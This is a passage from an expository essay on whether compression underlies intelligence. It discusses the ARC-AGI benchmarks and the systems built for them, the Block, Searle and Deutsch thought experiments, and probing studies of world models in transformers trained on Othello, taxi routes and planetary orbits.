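Chollet published a set of puzzles alongside his 2019 definition of intelligence to test how well a system learns from a few examples. The set was originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and is now called ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles also test the compression thesis fairly directly, because if the shortest description of a few examples usually captures the rule behind them, a program that searches for short descriptions should be able to solve the puzzles.

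Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the input grid of each pair into the output grid. The solver then receives a new input and has two attempts to produce its output with every cell correct. In one puzzle, a green line has to grow until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

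Each puzzle is supposed to have its own rule, so memorized answers should not help. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually acquire by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### Rules and corrections

Program induction is the search for a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. Many programs can do this, including one that stores the outputs, so the search needs a way to choose among them. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, it chooses the program with the smallest total number of bits for the program and the corrections to its output.

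Suppose a puzzle has three pairs of 6-by-6 grids. Each input shows a closed green outline on a black background, and the output is the same picture with the cells inside the outline coloured yellow. The three outlines enclose 4, 2 and 6 cells. Storing a cell takes log2(10), or 3.3 bits, because there are ten colours. Correcting a cell takes 8.5 bits, 5.2 for its position among the 36 cells and 3.3 for its colour. If the programming language has 32 instructions, each instruction takes 5 bits. Ignoring small overheads, the totals are as follows.

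| Program | Program bits | Correction bits | Total | Answer to the test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print three stored outputs | 359 | 0 | 359 | none |
| Copy the input | 5 | 102 | 107 | an empty outline |
| Copy the input, then fill enclosed cells with yellow | 13 | 0 | 13 | correct |

Copying the input saves more than two-thirds of the bits, because most cells don't change, but it gives the wrong answer. The right rule is far shorter than either alternative.

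The right rule is that short only because the language has an instruction for filling enclosed areas. If the program had to build that operation from 12 simpler instructions, the rule would take 68 bits. This is still less than 107, but a learner that had seen only the first two pairs would get a shorter description, 56 bits, by copying the input and correcting six cells. With so few examples, the choice of language can decide which rule is shortest. Bennett's point about vocabulary therefore matters more here than for a gigabyte of Wikipedia, where a few dozen extra bits make no difference.

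### Describing grids as objects

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) was one of the first attempts to solve the puzzles with MDL. Ferré's language describes grids as layers of coloured shapes on a background. A model of a puzzle has two templates, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. The input template might be "two solid rectangles, one on top of the other, on black", with gaps for their sizes, positions and colours. Fitting this template to a grid fills the gaps with values, which the output template uses to draw the answer. In one puzzle, the output takes its size from the lower rectangle and its background colour from the upper one.

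The code length covers the templates, the values in the gaps and a list of any cells the model gets wrong, so even an unfinished model has a score that the search can improve step by step. Suppose the model so far allows only one rectangle, and the grid shows a 2-by-2 yellow square on top of a 4-by-4 red one. The program can describe the grid as a red square with four wrong cells or as a yellow square with twelve. The red square needs fewer corrections, and adding a second rectangle to the model removes the remaining four.

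Given 30 seconds per puzzle, the program solved 29 of the 400 public training puzzles and 6 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. Ferré had expected to cover only a small share of them, because the language was limited to simple one-colour shapes and to adding and subtracting positions and sizes. The winning program in a 2020 competition had solved 20% of the secret puzzles by brute force. It tried chains of operations from a list of 142 that its author had written by hand, and its author didn't think this brought general AI any closer. Ferré's low score is probably better evidence about the language than about MDL, since no search can find a rule that its language can't express.

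AlexNot, a more recent program of this kind, does better on harder puzzles. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It has no neural network and uses an evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, using only about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Adding it to the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24.03% produced a score of 31.53%. AlexNot's search relies on hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and space, and compression is only one of the three principles behind it, as the paper's title suggests.

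### Letting the language grow

A program can add useful instructions to the language, so people don't have to write them all by hand. Suppose ten puzzles require filling an enclosed area, which takes 60 bits to spell out. Spelling it out separately for each puzzle takes 600 bits. Defining it once and giving it a name takes 60 bits for the definition and about 5 bits for each use, or about 110 bits in total. If it were used only once, the definition would make the total longer. We can therefore use the same MDL criterion that selects a program for one puzzle to choose which parts are worth adding to the language for many puzzles.

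DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, first searches for programs that solve a set of problems. It then looks for parts that the solutions have in common, rewriting the programs where necessary, and adds a part to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to predict which parts a new problem will need. Solutions that were too long to find become short enough for the next search to reach. For example, trying every chain of 12 instructions from a list of 32 means testing 2^60 programs, but once the library contains the whole chain as a single instruction, the search finds it almost immediately.

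Eric Pang entered a related system for ARC in 2025. According to Chollet and colleagues, it writes candidate solutions in Python, checks them against the examples, and builds a library of reusable parts to guide later attempts.

These systems answer part of Chollet's objection. A learner that shortens its descriptions across many tasks gets better at learning new ones, which is what he wants a measure of intelligence to reward. But a library helps only if later problems resemble earlier ones, and adding instructions makes programs that don't use them slightly longer. With 64 instructions instead of 32, each one takes 6 bits to specify instead of 5.

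### CompressARC

Searching through programs one at a time quickly becomes impractical. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu replace this search with gradually adjusting a neural network. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle.

The network takes a set of random numbers, z, and turns them into a probability for each colour in each cell of the puzzle, including the missing output. The program then draws colours from these probabilities. Since computers generate "random" numbers from a seed, a program that contained the right seeds, one for z and one for the colours, could reproduce the known grids exactly. The better the network's probabilities match the puzzle, the shorter the seeds can be.

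Finding actual seeds would take far too long, so CompressARC minimises an estimate of their length. In bits, the loss is

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + Σ log2(1/p),

where the second sum covers the known cells, and p is the probability the network gives to a cell's correct colour. This is the reconstruction error, and it corresponds to the correction bits in the earlier example. The first term is the cost of telling the network something specific about the puzzle. By default, each number in z comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which costs nothing. If the network needs a particular number to be close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, that costs about 5.5 bits. Training therefore favours networks that can reproduce the known grids from very little specific information. The missing output isn't part of the loss, and the network fills it in using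 whatever description it has found for the rest.

After 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC had solved 80 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles (20%) and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A U-Net, a standard type of image network, solved 3 of the evaluation puzzles (0.75%) when it also trained only on the demonstration pairs of the puzzle being solved.

Liao and Gu followed CompressARC through one puzzle in detail. Light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each box according to which side of the grid it is on. After 50 steps, the network had copied the light blue lines into its answer. By step 200 it was producing blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 most boxes had the right colour. At the start, z was spread over 18 arrays of numbers, but by the end only four of them still held any information. These four stored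 the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would describe the rule.

In some repeat runs, one of the four also dropped to zero, and CompressARC then usually failed to find the answer because shortening the description had removed something it needed. This looks like a failure of the search and not of MDL, since the grids should take more bits to reproduce without the table of colours. Still, a practical method can end up far from the shortest description.

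### How much was compression?

The network's design contains a lot of knowledge about the puzzles. Rotating or flipping a puzzle, swapping its colours or reordering its examples changes the network's output in exactly the same way, so the network doesn't have to learn that these changes don't affect the rule. Its layers include ready-made operations for moving a picture by one cell, adding up along a row, or carrying the largest value so far across a grid. The design also stores information in separate arrays according to its subject. For example, the table that matched colours to directions ended up in an array the designers had set aside for facts about colours and directions.

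Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to improve this design, though CompressARC never trains on them. Their changes to the design could be one reason it solved more training puzzles than evaluation puzzles, although the evaluation puzzles are also generally harder. CompressARC's failures also reflect its design, because its layers let it continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

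The U-Net lacks both the special design and the compression objective, so comparing against it can't show which one explains the result. Training the same network without the KL term, or adding the KL term to a plainer network, would be a better comparison.

The loss isn't a complete code length, either. The finished program would have to contain the trained weights for each puzzle, but the loss has no term for them. Four pairs of the largest grids take about 24,000 bits to store cell by cell. Even at one bit each, the weights would take 76,000 bits, so the full program would be longer than the puzzle it describes. The trained weights may carry much less information than that, but the loss doesn't measure how much. Liao and Gu also counted the reconstruction error more heavily than the KL term because this worked better, so CompressARC doesn't always balance the two exactly as MDL prescribes.

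The design itself can arguably be treated as compression. The program for the whole collection has to define the architecture only once, so an elaborate architecture shortens the total if it saves enough bits on each puzzle. If the architecture took 100,000 bits to write down, it would add 125 bits per puzzle across 800 puzzles. This accounting is legitimate, but the knowledge in the architecture came from Liao and Gu, not from the search. In Chollet's terms, that knowledge belongs with the priors, which his measure counts against a system.

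The scores that Liao and Gu collect from other methods also suggest that compression is one of several ways to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The scores come from different sets of these puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Training data | Puzzles tested | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | the puzzle being solved | public evaluation | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | the puzzle being solved | public evaluation | 20% |
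| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, reduced training | evaluation puzzles | public evaluation | 31% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | training and evaluation puzzles | public evaluation | 40.3% |
| Brute-force search through rules | none | secret | 40% |
| OpenAI's o3 at high effort (2024) | internet-scale data | semi-private | 87.5% |

Brute-force search, which used no training, solved about twice as many puzzles as CompressARC, but someone had to supply the rules it searched through. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small neural network trained on the puzzles as a group, did about as well as brute-force search.

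A plainer design can also do well if it has more puzzles to learn from. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on the training and evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It learned by predicting each pair of grids token by token, so its objective was ordinary log loss. Vakde notes that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. Several hundred examples can apparently replace much of what Liao and Gu built in by hand.

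Each of these systems needs both an objective and a source of prior knowledge, so treating this as a contest between compression and design would be too simple.

CompressARC is good evidence that a system can learn a surprising amount from a single puzzle by minimising the length of a description. It is much weaker evidence that compression alone would be enough to solve such puzzles, because its designers knew a lot about them in advance.

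### The tests in December 2026

Large pretrained models have since solved nearly all of the original puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2, and Vakde's transformer solved 7%.

Smaller systems have also improved greatly. The foundation's annual competition runs entries offline on secret puzzles, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires winners to publish their code. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%, and that four teams passed 85%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting systems during the test. A model with 76 million parameters, a thousand times as many as CompressARC, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training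 from scratch.

Adapting during the test usually means test-time training, in which a pretrained network trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering. The winners in 2024 and 2025 both used it. CompressARC goes further and does all of its training during the test.

In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the pairs of grids with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

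In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The model scored 99.9% with a provider's adapter, which preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. Faisal gives standard and adapter scores of 70.3% and 100% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard set-up, at 81.2%.

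Many successful systems for these games write programs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have a language model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with this system, though games that went badly got a second run at a higher effort setting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems. One of them, Retrodict, takes another action only after its proposed rule reproduces the recorded history. GPT-6 Astra did something comparable without being prompted to, turning each game into a compact set of logical rules with its own shorthand.

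This is program induction, but it explicitly applies only the half of MDL that limits corrections, which it does strictly by requiring a program to reproduce the record. A program that listed every frame so far would also meet that requirement, but it would be useless for planning. The preference for short, general rules seems to come mostly from the language model, which learned in training what sensible programs look like.

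### What the high scores show

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique appeared able to tackle ARC. Systems whose training began with predicting text now solve nearly all the puzzles in its first two versions. This is strong evidence against the view that predictors can only repeat what they have seen, because the systems had to infer the rules of the secret puzzles from a few examples. It also supports the claim that compression is a good way to build intelligent machines.

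It doesn't show that compression was sufficient. These models were also post-trained with rewards, and they reason at length before answering. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. They interpret such reasoning as a program in ordinary language, which would mean the more powerful system wrote a much longer program. A defender can answer that the reasoning is the search and only the resulting rule is the description. That seems right, but then much of the system's ability lies in how it searches, which the length of the rule doesn't measure.

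The two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar difficulty. GPT-6 Astra has the same weights in both, so it would compress a given text equally well, but its score rises from 62.7% to 99.9% when it can keep its reasoning. Compression measured on the model alone can't explain that difference. Qin and Zhang's proposal to count bits for a whole system, including its memory and tools, would fit the evidence better.

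On Chollet's measure, a high score after training on much of the internet doesn't establish high intelligence. In January 2026, he and his colleagues argued that AI systems' reasoning was still tied to the knowledge in their training data in a way that human reasoning is not. They thought that closing the remaining accuracy gap on the first two tests was mostly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap would require new ideas. The first part of that forecast has held up well, since the accuracy gap largely closed within the year.

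The second part is harder to assess. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so within a game it learns at least as efficiently as people do. How much experience it brought to the game is still disputed. Chollet's formula counts only relevant information, and nobody has worked out how much of a language model's training data is relevant to an unfamiliar game with coloured squares. The years of childhood and the results of evolution that people bring to the game are no easier to count.

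Systems that start with little data allow a cleaner comparison, but they are much weaker. The 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch solved about a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it was given, while at least two ordinary people solved each puzzle in that set without training. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and the new test is meant to measure whether systems can invent new ideas, not just apply known ones.

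## Can a system predict well without understanding?

Chollet warned against inferring intelligence from a machine's skill. Philosophers had already raised a similar worry by describing machines that would give the right answers without understanding anything.

### A table, a room and an oracle

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass the Turing test. The machine stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, all written out by its programmers. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block held that this machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to its programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour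 and how the system produces it.

A year earlier, John Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the symbols, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer wouldn't understand it just by running the same rules, because it would have nothing the man lacks. Some critics replied that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

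The physicist David Deutsch raised a different problem in his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*. Suppose we had an oracle that could predict the outcome of any experiment but explain nothing. Given a spaceship's design, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off but not tell us how to prevent this, so we would still need a theory to find a better design. Asking the oracle about every possible design would take too long. A ship with just 100 yes-or-no design choices has about 10^30 versions, and checking them all at a billion questions a second would take 40 trillion years. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, because it supplies the result of any experiment we carry out.

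Block and Searle deny that the predictor understands. Deutsch's example concerns the people who use the oracle. He doesn't describe how the oracle works, so his example leaves open whether the oracle itself understands physics.

### What shrinking the table shows

In the late 1990s the computer scientist David Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek defended the compression view by proposing that a machine be required both to pass the Turing test and to have a compressed representation of its subject matter. A lookup table has no such representation.

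The lookup table would be too large to build. Suppose the judge types 1,000 characters in an hour, and each character of sensible English carries about one bit of information. The judge could then type about 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, different texts, and the table needs at least one row for each. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. By comparison, the weights of Chinchilla 70B take up about 10^12 bits. Any machine we could build that passed the test would therefore have to exploit regularities in language and in the world.

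Block knew that nobody could build his machine, and claimed only that it was logically possible. The count therefore doesn't refute him, but it does make his machine a poor guide to real machines. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, makes a similar reply to the Chinese Room, arguing that no table can hold the infinitely many sequences there are to predict. This reply works if Searle's rulebook is a table, but his argument applies to programs of any kind, and a short program manipulates symbols by their shapes just as a long one does.

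Shrinking a table probably does not add understanding either. Suppose a table lists the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. It has a million entries of 11 bits each, or 11 million bits in total. Every row is the row above it shifted by one place, with one new number at the end. A program that uses this pattern needs to store only 1,999 numbers, or about 22,000 bits, so it compresses the table 500-fold. A program that can add might take a few hundred bits. The adding program can also compute 1,000 + 1,000, which is outside the table, but the shifting program cannot.

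The shifting program does capture the fact that moving one from the first number to the second leaves their sum unchanged. Compression on this scale shows that a program has found some structure, but not necessarily the structure that matters for new cases.

### Which structure?

Queloz and Beckmann build their account of understanding on this distinction. By their definition, a system understands a domain if it has a model of how the things in that domain are related, and this model makes the domain easier to predict and compress. To the objection that a zip program compresses a text without understanding it, they answer that the program exploits real structure, namely repeated strings and frequent symbols, but this is the structure of the text and not of what the text is about. They call compression "promiscuous" because one can shorten the same data by finding very different patterns in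 it.

They also explain that the difference matters because we often have to decide whom to trust before we have seen much of their work, and a good record under routine conditions may not last when conditions change. Understanding is a sign that it will. We test for understanding by asking people to explain themselves, giving them hard cases, asking what would happen if things were different, and checking whether their mistakes follow a pattern. Because people have to display their understanding and teach it, human understanding tends towards a few simple principles. A machine trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, and may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. Deutsch's oracle may be an example.

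This account will not satisfy Searle, who could say that a model inside a computer is just more symbols. But it reduces much of the dispute to whether a system trained only to predict has acquired a model of the right things, which experiments can address.

### A board inside a predictor

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs they enclose in a line. *Emergent World Representations*, a 2022 paper, introduced Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model. It learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. One version trained on games of random legal moves.

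The researchers then trained small separate models, called probes, to read particular facts from the network's internal activity. The probes could identify which squares were empty and which held black or white discs. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. This is much better evidence than the probe results alone, because it shows that the network uses the information.

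The network's encoding of the board at first appeared complicated and nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simple linear encoding, in which the network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than the disc's color. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear encoding, even in a single-layer network.

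Later results are less favourable. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the Othello networks' moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn new tasks. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, no better than one that started from random weights (0.71). The pretrained transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed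 the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. When the new task was to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. This task depends on the whole board, so the first transformer must have learned a good deal about it. The most likely explanation of these mixed results is that the network represents the board but organises that representation around what its training rewarded, which was knowing the legal moves.

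### A map inside a predictor

The 2024 paper's main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues represented the streets as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They generated routes between intersections and wrote each as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". They then trained three transformers to predict the next turn, one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes calculated with slightly altered street lengths, and one on random walks.

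All three networks predicted a legal turn almost 100% of the time. The first also found a true shortest route for 97% of the endpoint pairs that the researchers had excluded from its training. To test whether this skill depended on a map, the researchers took pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. The result is the same-place score in the table. They also forced the networks to take random detours.

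The last column gives the share of intersections that researchers could identify from each network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. It comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which examined the same three networks.

| Training routes | Same-place score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | Intersections identifiable |
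|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The result contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone did not seem to explain the impossible streets. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

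Beckmann and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about this network. They edited the activity that encoded the taxi's position so that it encoded a different intersection, one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time when the edit used a random intersection. The network therefore has an accurate map and uses it, but sometimes tracks the taxi's position incorrectly.

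This happens because the model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can take over. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of the training data, but 5.4% of the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes with no illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the same-place score from 0.52 to 0.69. The repair was incomplete, so other problems may remain, but the improvement is strong evidence against the claim that the model's map is incoherent.

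The network also stores intersections with the same legal moves close together, so confusing two of them often does no immediate harm. The Othello networks confused boards in a similar way, and here this tendency makes the network more robust.

The two networks trained on shortest routes are a better example of prediction without the right structure. They navigate very well under normal conditions, fail after a few detours, and show little sign of a complete map. (Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the current intersection in over 90% of examples from these networks. Beckmann and colleagues' figure counts every intersection equally, which may explain part of the difference, since busy intersections supply more of the examples.)

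The difference in training data probably explains why only the third network learned the map. A driver who always takes the shortest route needs to know only the streets on those routes, whereas on a random walk almost any street may come next.

### Kepler or Newton?

Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of planetary orbits. Newton explained them with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also discover this law.

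Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet from a small sample of true forces, reasoning that a network that had already learned Newton's laws would need few examples. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they applied the same search to the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

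Three general-purpose models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the remaining force values. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so a model may be able to state a law and still fail to recognise where it applies. The three models are now too old for these results to show how current models would do.

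Two papers from February 2026 reinterpret the orbit experiment. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged, training only a linear probe on its activity. In 50 unfamiliar settings, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the network after further training. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing had evidently made the force easier to estimate.

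This is good evidence that the original test was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. The probe's estimates were off by an average of 24.5%, and the formula recovered from them contained a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the sun's mass. Internò and colleagues also did not alter the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit would change, as other researchers had done with the Othello board and the taxi's position.

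In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the actual coordinates and added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions it received as input.

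| Past positions visible | How well a linear probe recovers the force (R²) | How well a linear probe recovers the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two past positions computed something very close to Newton's force, while the one given 100 fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. The second network also predicted more accurately, because a long record makes the fitted ellipse less sensitive to noise.

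### How low error can hide the wrong structure

These results are less surprising than they look, because the orbits contained little that would favor Newton's laws over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets, and according to the paper's appendix they calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation. Every orbit was therefore a perfect ellipse, which Kepler's laws describe as accurately as Newton's. The force on a planet is also proportional to its mass, but that mass has practically no effect on its orbit, so no predictor could have learned it from the orbits. The researchers allowed for this in their search for a formula by supplying two true forces from each test system, from which the missing constant could be calculated using Newton's law.

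They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again recovered a wrong law. But two isolated bodies still trace ellipses. Kepler's and Newton's theories would make different predictions if a third heavy body passed by, because only Newton's includes a way to add that body's pull.

Two models that give the same probabilities to everything in the training data have the same log loss, even if their structures are very different. Only a built-in bias, such as a limit on how many past positions a network can use, can make training produce one rather than the other.

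When the models differ only in rare situations, their average losses are nearly the same. If a predictor of taxi routes needs one extra bit per move in the 0.1% of positions where the taxi has travelled far and still has far to go, its average code length rises by only 0.001 bits per move. An ideal compressor could still gain by correcting the fault, which adds 4.7 million bits over the 4.7 billion tokens of random-walk training data, but an engineer looking at the average loss would probably not notice it.

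The 2024 paper gives an extreme example. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Yet on more than 99% of possible boards, every column still has room, so any move the model picks is legal.

### Were the predictors good enough?

A defender of the compression thesis can reply that these networks were not good enough predictors, and that better ones would have had the right structure. A theorem in the 2024 paper offers some support. If a model correctly predicts exactly which tokens can come next after every possible sequence, it has recovered all the rules that generate the sequences. But the theorem's condition covers sequences that never occur in training, so perfect prediction on the training data doesn't meet it.

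The reply could also become impossible to refute, because a defender could answer every failure by asking for still better prediction. To make it testable, researchers would have to choose the data, the measure of loss and the measure of structure in advance. They could then train several networks to successively lower loss on the same data, and test each with the same detours or unfamiliar solar systems. If the structure stopped improving while the loss was still approaching its minimum, the reply would fail for data of that kind.

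Some existing results come close to such a test. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk network through its training. It first learned which moves were legal and roughly where its destination was, and only later learned the exact location. As it did so, it got better at handling detours, which is what we would expect if the reply is right. The orbit results of Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the better predictor encoded the force less accurately. But their two networks were given different lengths of history, which a strict test would hold constant.

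Ellipses are the right structure for isolated planets, and a network that has learned them understands something about orbits. But it lacks a structure that would carry over to other problems.

The reply therefore seems most plausible when the data are varied enough that learning the right structure improves prediction. Random walks provided such data for the map of Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann make the same point about physics. Kepler's laws compress planetary positions well but leave moons, comets, tides and falling objects hard to predict, while Newton's laws shorten the description of all of these together. A natural next experiment, which none of these orbit studies ran, would be to train a network on such a mixture and see whether it came to encode the force.

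Under this defence, whether good compression is sufficient for understanding depends on what the system compresses. The defence also raises the question of how varied the data must be. There are proofs that an agent that can cope with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, but an ordinary collection of observations may contain few such changes.

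## Must a good predictor know what causes what?

More varied observations could have distinguished Kepler's laws from Newton's in the orbit experiment, but two theories about causes can fit the observations equally well no matter how much we observe. Someone who only watches a system may predict it perfectly and still not know what would happen if they changed it.

### Two coins that usually agree

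Suppose a machine produces pairs of results, X and Y. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 90% of the time. Encoding X takes one bit, and encoding Y for someone who knows X takes about 0.47 bits on average, so the shortest possible code averages about 1.47 bits per pair.

At least three mechanisms could produce these results. X may fall at random while Y copies it 90% of the time, or the reverse. Or X may always copy a hidden third coin, which Y copies 90% of the time. The table shows what happens under an intervention, when someone reaches into the machine and sets one of the coins.

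| Mechanism | Bits per pair | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.47 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 1.47 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 1.47 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An engineer who wants Y to be 1 should set X to 1 if the first mechanism is right, but setting X would not affect Y under the other two. Watching more pairs would not show which mechanism is right, because each possible pair has the same probability under all three. Compressing these data perfectly is therefore not enough to know how to act on the machine.

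### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, distinguishes three levels of question. The first, seeing, is about how likely Y is given that X has the value x. The second, doing, is about how likely Y would be if someone set X to x, written P(Y | do(x)). The third, imagining, is about what would have happened if X had been different, given what actually happened.

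*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which different levels of the hierarchy lead to different conclusions about a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves all of these patients and kills all the others. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors usually prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients develop.

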